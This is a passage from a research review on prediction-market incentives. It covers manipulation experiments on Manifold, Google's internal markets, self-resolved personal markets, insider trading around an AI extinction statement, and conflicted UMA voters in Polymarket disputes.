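Karger and colleagues' other study removed this connection to the truth. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19, and how many would die under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Each forecaster earned more for being closer to the other team's median. The teams could not communicate, yet they ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 (identical rankings would give 1).

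Agreement between the teams does not show that they were right, because both could read the same epidemiological models and news. Nobody can observe what the policies would have done, but the forecasts of deaths without any new policy can be compared with actual deaths. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but the country had already recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. The payment scheme may not have caused these errors, since other projections for 2020 were similar and the study had no comparison group paid on outcomes. Still, a sponsor relying only on the two teams' agreement would have had no warning of the errors.

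In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said their reported forecasts had sometimes differed from their beliefs, and they estimated the average difference at about 15%. The other 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

A forecaster has a reason to depart from their beliefs when they have information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues give the example of an article in an uncommon language. A forecaster who has read it should ignore it if nobody on the other team will find it. Their remedy is to use large teams. If each person has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, a team of 50 will miss it 0.5% of the time, while a team of 12, about the size they used, would miss it 28% of the time.

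### Paying forecasters before the answer arrives

In *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020) tested whether daily comparisons with other forecasters could keep people working on a question until the outcome was known. They hired 891 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to forecast 18 events in sport, politics, economics and entertainment. One question was whether bitcoin's price would go above $6,500 on the final day.

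Their version of peer prediction rewards a worker for agreeing with a peer on the same question and subtracts a penalty when the two workers' answers to different questions agree. If everybody answers 90% to everything, the reward and the penalty cancel out, so workers gain nothing from that kind of lazy agreement. They could earn a lot from it if the scheme only paid them for matching.

The experiment compared four schemes, each set to pay the same amount on average. Accuracy here is 1 minus the squared error of the workers' final forecasts.

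| Payment scheme | Workers | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, paid once the outcomes were known | 207 | 0.725 |
| Daily peer prediction payments | 220 | 0.720 |
| Brier score, plus a daily ranking based on peer prediction | 238 | 0.726 |
| Brier score and daily peer prediction payments, half each | 226 | 0.717 |

The differences between these averages were not statistically significant. Workers who received daily peer payments came back more often and changed their forecasts more, but the extra activity did not make them more accurate and may have reduced accuracy on easy questions. When Mandal and colleagues used one standard method to combine the most active workers' forecasts, accuracy on easy questions was 0.99 with payment on outcomes and 0.92 with peer payments alone. They suspect that daily payments gave people the wrong incentives on questions that needed few updates.

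The experiment lasted only seven days. Mandal and colleagues consider this too short to reveal the benefit they expected from daily rankings, but they warn that a longer experiment is difficult because workers on Mechanical Turk talk to each other. Communication would also be a problem for the payment scheme. They cite an experiment by Gao and others (2014), which showed that a small group can learn to collude when researchers repeatedly ask its members for private information.

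These experiments suggest that other people's forecasts can be a workable substitute for the answer when nobody has a stake in what it is, but none of the experiments included a participant who stood to gain from a wrong answer.

### Paid manipulators and random bets

Researchers have studied traders with an outside motive mainly in ordinary markets, where an independent outcome decides the payments. In a laboratory experiment, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave traders partial clues about the value of an asset and promised some of them a bonus for a higher price. These manipulators tried to push the price up, but prices were about as accurate as in markets without them. The other traders expected the bias and changed the prices at which they would trade.

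Rasooly and Rozzi reached a less comforting conclusion in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, the field experiment on Manifold. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets, each with at least ten traders, to three groups. They bought YES shares in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought NO shares in another until it fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. No bet cost more than 200 mana, or about $2 at the rate then used to convert mana into charitable donations.

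The bets opened a 10-point gap between the average prices in the YES and NO groups. The gap would have closed if other traders had fully corrected the prices.

| Time after the bet | Remaining gap in percentage points | Share of the shift that traders had reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

Most of the correction in the first month came in the first week. The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already resolved, whose prices should have been close to 0% or 100% regardless of the bet. Among the markets still open, the gap was 5.9 points.

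Traders reversed more of the price shift in busier markets. After a week, they had reversed about half of it in markets with relatively high trading volume on the day before the bet, compared with 19% in the rest. They had reversed 33% in markets with more traders than the median and 17% in those with fewer. For questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a site that collects probability forecasts without trading, the figure was 47%, compared with 23% for other questions. A second source of forecasts presumably made traders less likely to treat Manifold's price as information. Of these three differences, only the one for recent volume was significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also caution that they did not assign these characteristics at random, so something else about the markets might explain the differences.

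Manifold later introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them, shifting prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72 per market. Prices again moved only part of the way back over six days. They may have done so faster than in the play-money markets, but the sample was too small to be sure.

Two differences between the laboratory and Manifold help explain the conflicting results. The laboratory traders knew that some participants wanted a higher price, so they could allow for it. On Manifold, nobody knew that the bets were random, and a 5-point move looked like a reaction to news. The laboratory traders also had clues about the asset's value, whereas a Manifold user looking at a question about next year's politics may have little information besides the current price.

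In simulations of Rasooly and Rozzi's model, 11 traders with widely different opinions reverse only about 40% of a price shift, even if they learn nothing from the price, because each is willing to risk only a limited amount. If they adopt the market price as their own belief, they reverse none of it. Traders reverse more of the shift when there are more of them or when they agree more about the right price.

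Another difference is that Hanson, Oprea and Porter measured accuracy, while Rasooly and Rozzi measured whether a shift in the price lasted. Moving a correct price by 5 points adds only 0.0025 to its expected Brier score, and the 2.8 points that remained on each side after 60 days add less than 0.001. A laboratory experiment with a handful of markets could not detect such a small loss of accuracy. So a manipulator may be able to move a price for months without making the market noticeably worse at forecasting, but the shift could still change a decision that depends on whether the price crosses 50%.

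Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, since a determined manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the amounts. This is plausible for small markets. But a larger price shift would also look more suspicious and offer other traders a bigger profit for correcting it. Their experiment did not vary the size of the shift within either set of markets.

Other laboratory results are mixed. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) presents experimental evidence against the view that markets withstand manipulation. In an older experiment with real betting, described by Rasooly and Rozzi, Camerer (1998) placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. But a race settles the question almost immediately, and regular racegoers may largely agree on what the odds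 should be.

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied much larger manipulators, but only in a computer simulation. They gave 100 simulated traders noisy information about an election and added one rich trader, or "whale", who overestimated a candidate's standing by 10 points. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to distort the price meaningfully. Their mathematical analysis gives a simple rule for the size of the lasting error:

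error in the price = whale's share of the money × whale's own error

A whale with 40% of the money and an error of 10 points moves the price by 4 points. When the other traders relied heavily on the market price, the distortion faded more slowly and the price could swing back and forth. Well-informed traders made money at the whale's expense, which is consistent with the usual argument about manipulation.

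The 40% figure comes from a simulation and is not an estimate for any real market. The simulated traders keep receiving information that is correct on average, so they are bound to pull the price back toward the truth. Real traders often don't receive such information, which is probably why Rasooly and Rozzi could move real prices for two months with about $2 per market. Smart and colleagues also assume that the price doesn't affect the election.

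### Forecasts that voters and managers can see

Experiments on voters suggest that this last assumption may be wrong. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, studied how people react to election forecasts expressed as a candidate's chance of winning. Such forecasts can easily make a close race sound like a landslide. In a two-candidate race, a candidate expected to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points, has about an 84% chance of winning.

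In the experiments, probability forecasts made people more certain about who would win and confused many of them. To study turnout, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes used a game in which players paid to vote and gained if their side won. Players were less willing to pay for a vote when the forecast made the result look certain, which is sensible if a vote matters only when the race is close.

Lower turnout does not change who wins or make the forecast less accurate if both sides' supporters stay at home in equal proportions. But if the favourite's supporters are more likely to stay at home, a forecast of an easy win makes that win less likely. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes found signs that forecasts affect the leading candidate more, and they raised the possibility that this hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016. They also found that people who expected a decisive result that year were less likely to report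 having voted. This is a correlation in survey data, and people who expect a decisive result may differ from other voters in many ways.

The game is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. Real voters may vote out of habit or duty, and they see many forecasts along with news, advertisements and polls. In 2026, Smart and colleagues still described the feedback between prediction market prices and elections as "empirically unresolved". Measuring this feedback directly would require showing different prices to different voters during a real campaign and then checking who voted, which would raise ethical problems.

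In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) describe a laboratory experiment in which managers could use market prices to choose a policy. When manipulators were in the market, the managers made too little use of the information in the prices. They also chose worse policies when they suspected manipulation but there was none. A market can therefore remain accurate despite manipulators, as Hanson, Oprea and Porter found, and still lose much of its value because the people it is meant to inform don't trust its prices.

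### Traders who control both the outcome and the ruling

In the experiments on self-resolution and price manipulation described here, traders could influence the price but not the event. Participants in Canterbury and Melbourne could not add black balls to the urn, and those on Prolific could not change the weather. Rasooly and Rozzi included only markets that depended on external events, which excludes questions like whether a student will finish a thesis. The voters in *Projecting Confidence* could affect the result of their game, but they were not betting on a forecast of it.

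Experiments have only partly tested what happens when forecasters control how a question is resolved. Traders in a self-resolving market collectively produce the official answer, but Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams gave their traders no reason to prefer one answer to another. In the reciprocal scoring experiments, too, no forecaster's job or reputation depended on the result.

A trader who can both change an event and misreport it is more dangerous than these separate experiments suggest, because they can choose whichever does them less harm. For example, a student who holds NO shares in a market on whether they will finish their thesis can stop writing and lose their degree, or finish and resolve the market NO anyway, which may bring only some angry comments. An experiment that allowed only one of these options would underestimate how often people cheat when they have both.

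A laboratory could study this fairly cheaply. One participant would try to solve, say, 15 puzzles in half an hour while others bet on whether they would succeed. The experimenter could vary whether the solver was allowed to bet, and whether the solver or a computer announced the result. With a hidden log of the puzzles, the experimenter could check whether solvers who had bet against themselves slowed down, how often they lied about the result, and whether the price had predicted either. Records of real markets rarely include such a log. The experimenter could also vary the size of the bets to test whether position limits help.

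## Records of markets about their own authors and traders

Manifold users have in effect run thousands of rough versions of the puzzle experiment by posting questions about their own futures, betting on them and announcing the results. The site's public records show who traded, when and at what price, but not whether a user who claimed to have gone to the gym three times really went.

Chen and colleagues used these records to compare self-markets, in which authors ask about their own futures, with external markets on subjects such as elections and sport. In October 2026, they downloaded the site's list of 194,347 markets and found their 6,150 self-markets by searching for questions beginning with phrases such as "Will I" or "Can I". They counted a market as external only if its question contained no first-person words. They compared the self-markets mainly with 6,272 external markets by people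 who had never asked about themselves, and also with 4,486 external markets by the people who had written the self-markets.

### Rebuilding prices from orders

Manifold records orders, not all of which become trades. A trader can offer to buy at a stated price, wait days for somebody to accept, and then cancel whatever part of the order nobody has taken. Counting every order as a trade would credit people with shares they never owned, but ignoring cancelled orders would miss the 17% of purchases that came from orders the trader later cancelled.

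Chen and colleagues therefore built two histories of each market. One records the probability before and after every order, which gives the price at any moment. The other lists purchases and when they happened. The final price in the first history matched Manifold's figure in 99.4% of markets, compared with 91.9% for a history that left out cancelled and unfilled orders.

### Prices that were too hopeful

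The self-markets resolved YES 45.0% of the time, but their final prices averaged 49.4%, an overstatement of 4.4 percentage points. External markets by other authors overstated YES by 0.9 points. Most of the error was in markets that still looked uncertain at the end. Among those with a final price between 20% and 80%, self-markets overstated YES by 9.4 points and external markets by 1.2.

Part of the difference arises because 37% of self-markets ended in that middle range, compared with 17% of external ones, and prices there have more room for error. Chen and colleagues therefore compared markets within the same ten-point price band, adjusting for trading volume, duration and similar features. This reduced the difference from 3.5 points to 2.2.

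People who ask about their own lives may also differ from other authors, for instance by attracting friendlier traders or resolving all their questions more strictly. Chen and colleagues therefore took the 1,222 people who had written both self-markets and external markets, and compared the two kinds within each person. This comparison cancels out any habit that affects all of a person's markets equally. The difference was still 1.9 points, with a standard error of 0.7.

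The comparison cannot control for a habit that applies only to questions about oneself, such as judging one's own goals generously. But generous judging would count some failures as successes, so the true overstatement would be larger than 4.4 points.

This bias explains little of the gap in Brier scores (0.105 against 0.049), which comes mainly from how poorly self-market prices separated successes from failures. Chen and colleagues estimated a correction from markets that had ended before 2025 and applied it to later ones, lowering each price slightly. This improved the Brier score of self-markets by only 1.5%, and the data are consistent with no improvement.

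### How other traders introduced the error

About 95% of self-markets opened at the default price of 50%, so authors rarely set an optimistic starting point. The table shows how much more self-markets overstated YES than external markets did at the same price, in points. A negative number means self-markets overstated it less.

| Time | All markets | Markets whose author never traded |
|---|---|---|
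| Opening | −3.0 | 1.2 |
| One hour after opening | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| One day after opening | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| One week before close | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Final price | 2.4 | 3.7 |

The error appeared within a day and was larger where the author never traded, so it did not come mainly from authors buying YES to talk up their own chances. Nor did it come mainly from authors who bought NO and then gave up, although that would also leave prices too high. (An author who traded through a second account would escape this test.)

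On the first day, other people lowered external prices by an average of 4.5 points, toward the rate at which such events usually happen. They lowered the prices of most self-markets by only 0.8 points, even though fewer than half of those goals succeeded. But when a self-market was about something the author would not want, such as a relapse or an illness, traders lowered the price by an average of 6.4 points on the first day, and the final prices showed almost no overstatement.

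Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether traders were rooting for the author or took a stated goal as evidence because they knew little else about the person. Only 294 markets clearly named an unwanted outcome, and the difference between these and other self-markets is not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. People who had interacted with the author on the site were no better than strangers at picking the winning side.

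### What the author's trades added

As mentioned earlier, the author accounted for 38% of the movement toward the eventual answer in self-markets and 9% in external ones. These are the average movements behind those figures, in percentage points:

| Who placed the orders | Self-markets | External markets by other authors |
|---|---|---|
| The author | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Other people | 18.7 | 34.0 |
| Automated traders | −1.5 | −0.1 |
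| Total | 27.8 | 37.3 |

Almost half of the author's contribution to self-markets came on the final day, so for most of a market's life the price left out much of what the author knew.

By the final day, authors know the most about their progress, can often still decide the result with one more evening's work, and are about to announce the answer. Any of these advantages would lead an author to buy the winning side late, so the late timing does not show why the author's trades were informative.

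If the author's advantage were the same on goals that other people can check as on goals that only the author can judge, dishonest rulings would be a less likely explanation for it. Chen and colleagues asked two research assistants to sort questions into these two groups, but the assistants agreed on only 55% of them, too few for a reliable comparison. A title such as "Will I finish my thesis?" leaves out details that determine whether a stranger could verify the outcome.

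The authors' profits give some indirect evidence about whether they arranged to win their bets. Authors bought the winning side of their self-markets 4.0 percentage points more often than strangers in the same markets, but they bought late, at prices that already reflected much of what they knew. After allowing for the price paid, they earned 0.7 points less per share than strangers buying on the same day (standard error 1.7). If authors had routinely bought at low prices and then arranged to win, they should have earned noticeably more. A small number could still have done so without much effect on the average.

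Some influence on the outcome may also be welcome. Manifold Markets' *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted*, an article about a different kind of market, mentions that questions about oneself can provide extra motivation and accountability. Few people would want to prevent a student from buying YES and then working harder to win the bet, even though this changes the outcome.

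### Missing markets and unplanned tests

Chen and colleagues excluded markets that authors had cancelled, left unresolved or resolved to a probability instead of YES or NO. Cancelling a market returns everybody's stakes, so an author who was about to lose a bet could cancel to avoid the loss. Authors cancelled 5.0% of self-markets and 4.6% of external ones, so there is no sign that this was common.

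About 8% of self-markets had no YES or NO answer. If all of them had ended in NO, the overstatement would have been 7.9 points, and if all had ended in YES, it would have been zero. Neither extreme is likely, but people may well be more likely to abandon a question after abandoning the goal. The sample also excludes markets in which nobody except the author bought shares, so the results don't cover goals that other people ignored.

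Chen and colleagues did not preregister the study, so they could have chosen, even unintentionally, the analysis that gave the most striking result after seeing the data. They repeated the main comparison in 25 ways, changing the price they used, the markets they included and the method of adjustment. In every version, self-markets overstated YES by 2.2 to 5.7 points more than external markets did, so the main result probably does not depend on the choice of analysis. Their explanations for the result rest on less data and on tests that were more exploratory.

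### Employees who bet on their own projects

Companies run internal prediction markets partly because bad news often doesn't reach senior managers. An employee who would not tell an executive that a project is late might bet on it anonymously, but may also be able to delay the project.

Google ran one of the largest of these experiments between 2005 and 2007. More than 1,400 employees traded in 270 markets, and each quarter they could exchange their play money for tickets in a raffle with $10,000 in prizes. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that prices were reasonably accurate overall but too favourable to Google. In markets with two possible outcomes, shares in the outcome that was better for Google traded at an average of 0.46 but paid out an average of about 0.20.

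Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) broke this optimism down by topic in *Corporate Prediction Markets*. Cowgill had worked at Google and helped create the markets, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

| Topic | Number of markets | Overpricing of the best outcome, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Project completion | 38 | 23.9 |
| Product quality | 22 | 8.5 |
| Demand for Google's products | 51 | 3.9 |
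| External news | 42 | −10.9 |

The bias was largest for deadlines, which employees could influence most. It was not statistically different from zero for quality or demand, and traders were too pessimistic about external news.

Employees may have bet on success to impress managers, who could see the prices on the company's internal home page. People working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz report that these trades tended to be optimistic, though the statistical evidence is clear only for the friends. Other patterns suggest that much of the optimism was sincere. Newly hired employees were more optimistic than their colleagues, and when Google's share price rose 2%, the prices of good outcomes rose 3 to 4 points. The bias also faded over the two and a half years, although employees presumably still wanted to impress their managers in 2007.

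### Accuracy compared with other forecasts

Company markets did well against the forecasts that managers would otherwise have used. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in the journal version of *Corporate Prediction Markets*, report mean squared errors up to 25% lower than those of experts at three companies. The earlier version gives the details:

| Company and subject | Source of the expert forecast | Market's error relative to the expert's |
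|---|---|---|
| Google, demand for products | Ranges chosen by product managers | 27% lower |
| Ford, weekly car sales | Professional forecaster | 26% lower |
| Koch Industries, economic figures | Ranges or midpoints chosen by experts | 8–9% lower |

The improvement at Ford could be due to chance (p = 0.10), because it is based on only 78 comparisons. At Google, the product managers may have put less effort into choosing ranges for a market than they would for an official forecast.

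None of these comparisons involves project deadlines. The evidence that company markets beat experts therefore comes from questions that traders could influence little or not at all, while the largest bias comes from questions they could influence directly. Koch's markets, which were almost entirely about events outside the company, showed hardly any bias. That fits the idea that traders' influence over outcomes causes bias, but Koch also used a small, hand-picked group of traders who averaged 220 trades each, which may also explain the result.

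Some companies have gone further and let traders determine the outcome they are betting on. Ford initially paid employees for predicting whether focus groups would like new car features, but after about two weeks it switched to paying them according to the market's final prices. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not obtain the focus group results for the later markets, so they could not check whether accuracy suffered.

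General Electric ran markets in which employees proposed ideas and traded on which were best. Strumpf (2009), introducing *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets*, notes that employees who had proposed ideas traded unusually. They could benefit if the market ranked their own idea first, and trading ended before the company tried any of the ideas.

### Whether the markets changed the projects

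Strumpf also warns that employees might sabotage a project to profit from a bet. Google's projects missed their deadlines more often than market prices implied, which optimism explains better than sabotage, though either could produce it. The people working on those projects leaned toward betting on success, if anything, and they earned no unusual profits. The prizes were also worth only about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter.

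The clearest sign of an altered outcome comes from a manager who reacted to a forecast, not from a trader. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees bet heavily that it would fail again. At a company meeting, a senior executive joked about the market, claiming to be "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing," and announced changes to the search. Google made the hire that quarter, but the six earlier failures might have led to the same changes without the market.

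Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to measure such effects by randomly choosing which of Google's goals would have a market. They gave up because there were too few goals to detect any plausible effect. If Google's experiment was too small, most other companies' markets will be too.

Managers can also influence whether a forecast exists. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted internal markets that had predicted trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. Published records may therefore understate how useful company markets are and how threatening they are to managers.

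### The market on the AI extinction statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. Leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies had agreed to sign it. On 20 May, a Manifold user who already knew about the plan created three markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. The next day, the user bought YES in the May market.

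According to Manifold Markets, other traders noticed that a newcomer was betting on a market the newcomer had created and would resolve. Some feared that the newcomer planned to resolve it YES whatever happened. Manifold's staff promised to correct a false resolution, so that traders could bet on the statement rather than on the newcomer's honesty.

The Center then privately asked the author to delete the market, because an early leak could have spoiled the launch. The author sold their YES shares, which lowered the price of YES even though the author expected the event to happen. Manifold declined to delete the market. The author tried to hide it by removing it from the site's listings and concealing comments, but this attracted more attention.

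Several other people with inside information were also buying YES. Some agreed not to push the price above 55% so they could keep buying cheaply, and they filled the comments with jokes to make the trading look like a prank. One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that someone had inside information, but still put the chance of publication in May at only 55% and lost mana by betting on NO. On 30 May, shortly before the Center announced the statement, the price was 59%. A signatory then saw the statement appear online and pushed the price to 92%.

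Insider trading usually makes a price more accurate, and here it did alert outsiders that something was coming. But the insiders profited by revealing as little as possible, and by working together they kept the price well below the probability their information supported. The price might have risen faster if they had competed. The market could also have affected what it was forecasting, because the Center feared that public speculation would force it to publish before it was ready.

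### Vague questions and the person who answers them

An author does not have to be dishonest for traders to start forecasting the author instead of the event. Vague wording is enough. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of finishing a complete thesis by Friday, a 30% chance of having only a rough draft, and a 20% chance of having nothing usable. If the market asks only whether the student will "finish", and traders think there is a probability *q* that the student will count a rough draft, the correct price is

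0.50 + 0.30 × *q*

The price can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.80 without any change in how the thesis is going. A trader who learns that the student is easily satisfied can make money without knowing anything about the thesis. A student who holds YES shares can count the rough draft without clearly breaking any rule, which makes this kind of manipulation hard to prove.

The problem is worse for political questions. Manifold users bet on whether Russia would use chemical or biological weapons in 2022. One author said that if an attack seemed ambiguous, the market might resolve to a percentage based on the author's view of who was responsible. With enough money at stake, a sensible trader would have studied the author's opinions on Russia and Ukraine as carefully as news from the war.

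Unexpected events can expose gaps in a market's wording. Traders in another market bet on how much of a day would pass before someone used a "big red button" to take down a website's front page. The page went down within hours because a bug let unauthorised users press the button. A trader who saw this could reasonably have bet that the market would resolve to about 10%. But the author decided that the incident did not count and let trading continue, and the price rose to about 30%. The author eventually cancelled the market, which returned everyone's stakes.

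Traders can ask authors how they would rule in a particular case, and a public answer helps everyone. But a trader can also bet on a guess about the answer before asking, then be the first to bet again when it arrives. Someone other than the author can also review questions. In a later internal market at Google, any employee can write a question and a team of moderators amends unclear ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*.

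More precise rules also have a drawback, because the question they define may not be the one people wanted answered. A Kalshi market was titled "Will student loan debt be forgiven?", but its rules required a law or an executive order. When the US government announced debt relief by another route, traders who had relied on the title lost money even though they had forecast the event correctly.

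## Records of disputes decided by voters who hold bets

When traders on Polymarket disagree about an outcome, a separate service called UMA puts the question to a vote among the owners of its cryptocurrency. The person who wrote the question does not decide the answer, so they cannot rule on their own bets. However, Osipovich and Kessler (2026), in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, report that most voters are anonymous and that nothing prevents them from voting on markets in which they have a stake.

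### From a proposed answer to a vote

UMA's procedure is an optimistic oracle. An oracle supplies facts about the outside world to a program on a blockchain, and an optimistic one accepts a proposed answer unless somebody disputes it. Polymarket's documentation describes the steps:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, usually $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market resolves, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
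3. After a dispute, someone makes a second proposal, which also stands unless somebody disputes it.
4. A second dispute sends the question to UMA's token holders. They debate it for 24 to 48 hours on Discord, a chat service, and then vote for about 48 hours.

To vote, people must stake their tokens (lock them up as a deposit), and each staked token counts as one vote. According to UMA's *FAQs*, votes are secret for the first 24 hours, and voters reveal them over the next 24. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a technical description of the voting system, says that a ruling requires votes from at least 5 million tokens, and that 65% of all staked tokens must back the same answer. Otherwise the vote moves to another round.

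Few markets reach a vote. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs the record from blockchain data and counts 1,604 disputes and 159,447 proposals, a rate of about 1%. Polymarket told Barron's that 0.21% of its markets had gone to a vote in the previous 12 months (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). Many disputes are routine. More than half of the challenges studied in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) arose because someone had proposed an answer too early.

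Disputed markets can be very large. Briefs (2026), summarising a Bloomberg analysis, reports 230 contested contracts in April 2026, with more than $1 billion in trading volume. In June, a single disputed market on peace with Iran had a volume of $345 million (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Volume counts a share every time it changes hands, so the amount that depends on a ruling is smaller than these figures suggest.

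### Voting with the expected majority

UMA voters lose 0.1% of their stake each time they back a losing answer or fail to vote, and the winning voters share what they lose. UMA treats whichever answer reaches the threshold as correct, so voters can win even if their answer is wrong about the event.

Suppose a voter has staked tokens worth $10,000 and is certain that YES is right, but thinks NO has a 70% chance of winning. If everyone votes and the winning answer gets 80% of the votes, voters who chose the losing answer lose 0.1% of their stake and those who chose the winning answer gain 0.025% of theirs.

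| Vote | Result if YES wins (30%) | Result if NO wins (70%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | +$2.50 | −$10.00 | −$6.25 |
| NO | −$10.00 | +$2.50 | −$1.25 |

The voter does better by backing an answer they believe is wrong. UMA acknowledges that voters are "incentivized to vote with the majority", but argues that secrecy prevents them from copying each other. Each voter then has to guess what the others will choose, and the truth is the obvious guess. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams made a similar argument for self-resolving markets. The argument is convincing for a question like who won an election, but less so when the evidence is unclear or when large voters announce their choice in advance.

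Devor describes a Polymarket dispute from March 2026, when traders had about $12 million in contracts on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March, a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced on Discord that they were voting YES. The price of YES climbed to 96.5%. There was no fresh news of a conversation, so traders were apparently using the announcement to predict the vote. Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved NO.

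The penalty also doesn't depend on how much a voter has bet. Freeman and colleagues' arbiters, by contrast, receive a reward large enough to outweigh what they could gain on their shares. Suppose the voter with $10,000 staked also owns 1,000 NO shares and expects YES to win. Voting NO costs them about $12.50 (the $10 penalty plus the $2.50 they would have earned), but gains them $1,000 if their vote decides the result. Voting NO therefore pays if their vote has more than about a 1% chance of being decisive.

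That chance is tiny for most small voters, so a bet gives them little reason to vote dishonestly, but it is much larger for the biggest voters. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets since updated, reports that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the 13 largest more than 65%, enough to pass any ruling. One person can own several wallets (cryptocurrency accounts), so fewer than 13 people may control these votes, but a wallet can also hold tokens pooled by many people.

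### How often voters have bets

Osipovich and Kessler examined blockchain data on UMA's voters and their bets. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that they linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. They also found that in roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake.

*Strange Judges*, a newsletter article about the same investigation, puts the number at more than 300 disputes. The two versions are compatible if the investigation covered about 1,500 disputes. That is plausible for a year's data, since Polymarket had more than 1,150 disputes in the first four and a half months of 2026. BitcoinWorld's *Polymarket Under Fire* reports that 20% of the *judges* had a stake, which looks like a misreading of the finding.

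The 60% figure shows that voters and traders are largely the same community, but not that 60% of voters had a conflict of interest in any particular dispute, because a voter with a Polymarket account may never have bet on the disputed market.

Devor's analysis for Barron's found conflicts more often. It covered a random sample of 50 markets that UMA voters had resolved over a recent four-month period. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the market, and in every case the vote matched the bet. Two voters in the Trump–Xi market, for example, held NO positions and voted NO.

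Chance cannot explain the difference between 36 in 50 and one in five, since a sample of 50 has a margin of error of only about 12 percentage points. The two analyses may have covered different kinds of disputes, since Barron's sampled only those that had reached a vote, while the Journal's total may include those that ended with the second proposal. The two publications may also have required different levels of confidence in the link between a voter and a trading account before counting a conflict. Both could only detect links that appear in public data, so they would miss a voter who carefully kept the two accounts separate.

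### Why a matching vote may be honest

Honest voters would also produce a perfect match between votes and bets. Someone who reads the rules of the Trump–Xi market and concludes that the evidence is too weak has reason to both buy NO and vote NO. Polymarket also lets people trade during the vote, so someone who has decided to vote NO and expects NO to win can then buy NO shares. A trader who changes their mind can sell before voting, which removes a mismatch from the data.

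A better test would look at what voters do when new evidence contradicts their bets. For example, researchers could check whether, after Polymarket's statement on the Trump–Xi market, voters who held YES shares switched less often than voters with no position. They could also ask people with no stake to rule on past disputes without seeing the result, and check whether conflicted voters were wrong more often than others. The Journal's and Barron's findings show that many voters had a motive to misjudge, but not how often they did.

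Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Barron's that the conflicted votes were too small to have changed any outcome. Subtracting those votes from the totals would test his claim directly but would miss their influence on other voters. Because UMA penalizes voters who don't side with the majority, a large voter who announces a choice early can sway voters who have no bets.

Some voters defend voting on markets in which they hold bets. Chepkova reports that the organisation UMA.rocks removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets while holding positions in them, and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest".

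Voters who hold bets can have more reason to study the evidence than other voters do. A voter with $1,000 staked loses only $1 for a wrong ruling. At $12 an hour, which Liu and colleagues use as a reasonable rate for checking evidence, $1 pays for five minutes of reading. A trader with $5,000 at stake has a reason to read everything, but also a reason to look mainly for evidence that supports their bet. More importantly, traders can share their research on Discord without voting, so UMA could bar them from voting without losing what they know, if it could identify them.

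### What it costs to win a vote

UMA's main defence is that corrupting a vote would cost more than it could earn. When Devor's article appeared, a UMA token cost $0.51 and all tokens were worth about $46 million in total. UMA says an attacker would have to acquire 65% of all tokens, which would cost about $30 million at that price, and more in practice because buying that many would raise the price.

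However, the 65% threshold applies only to *staked* tokens. Suppose voters have staked a quarter of the tokens, worth $11.5 million. An outsider would have to buy and stake about $21.4 million worth of additional tokens to hold 65% of the enlarged total, but a group of existing voters could reach the threshold with $7.5 million worth of tokens they already hold.

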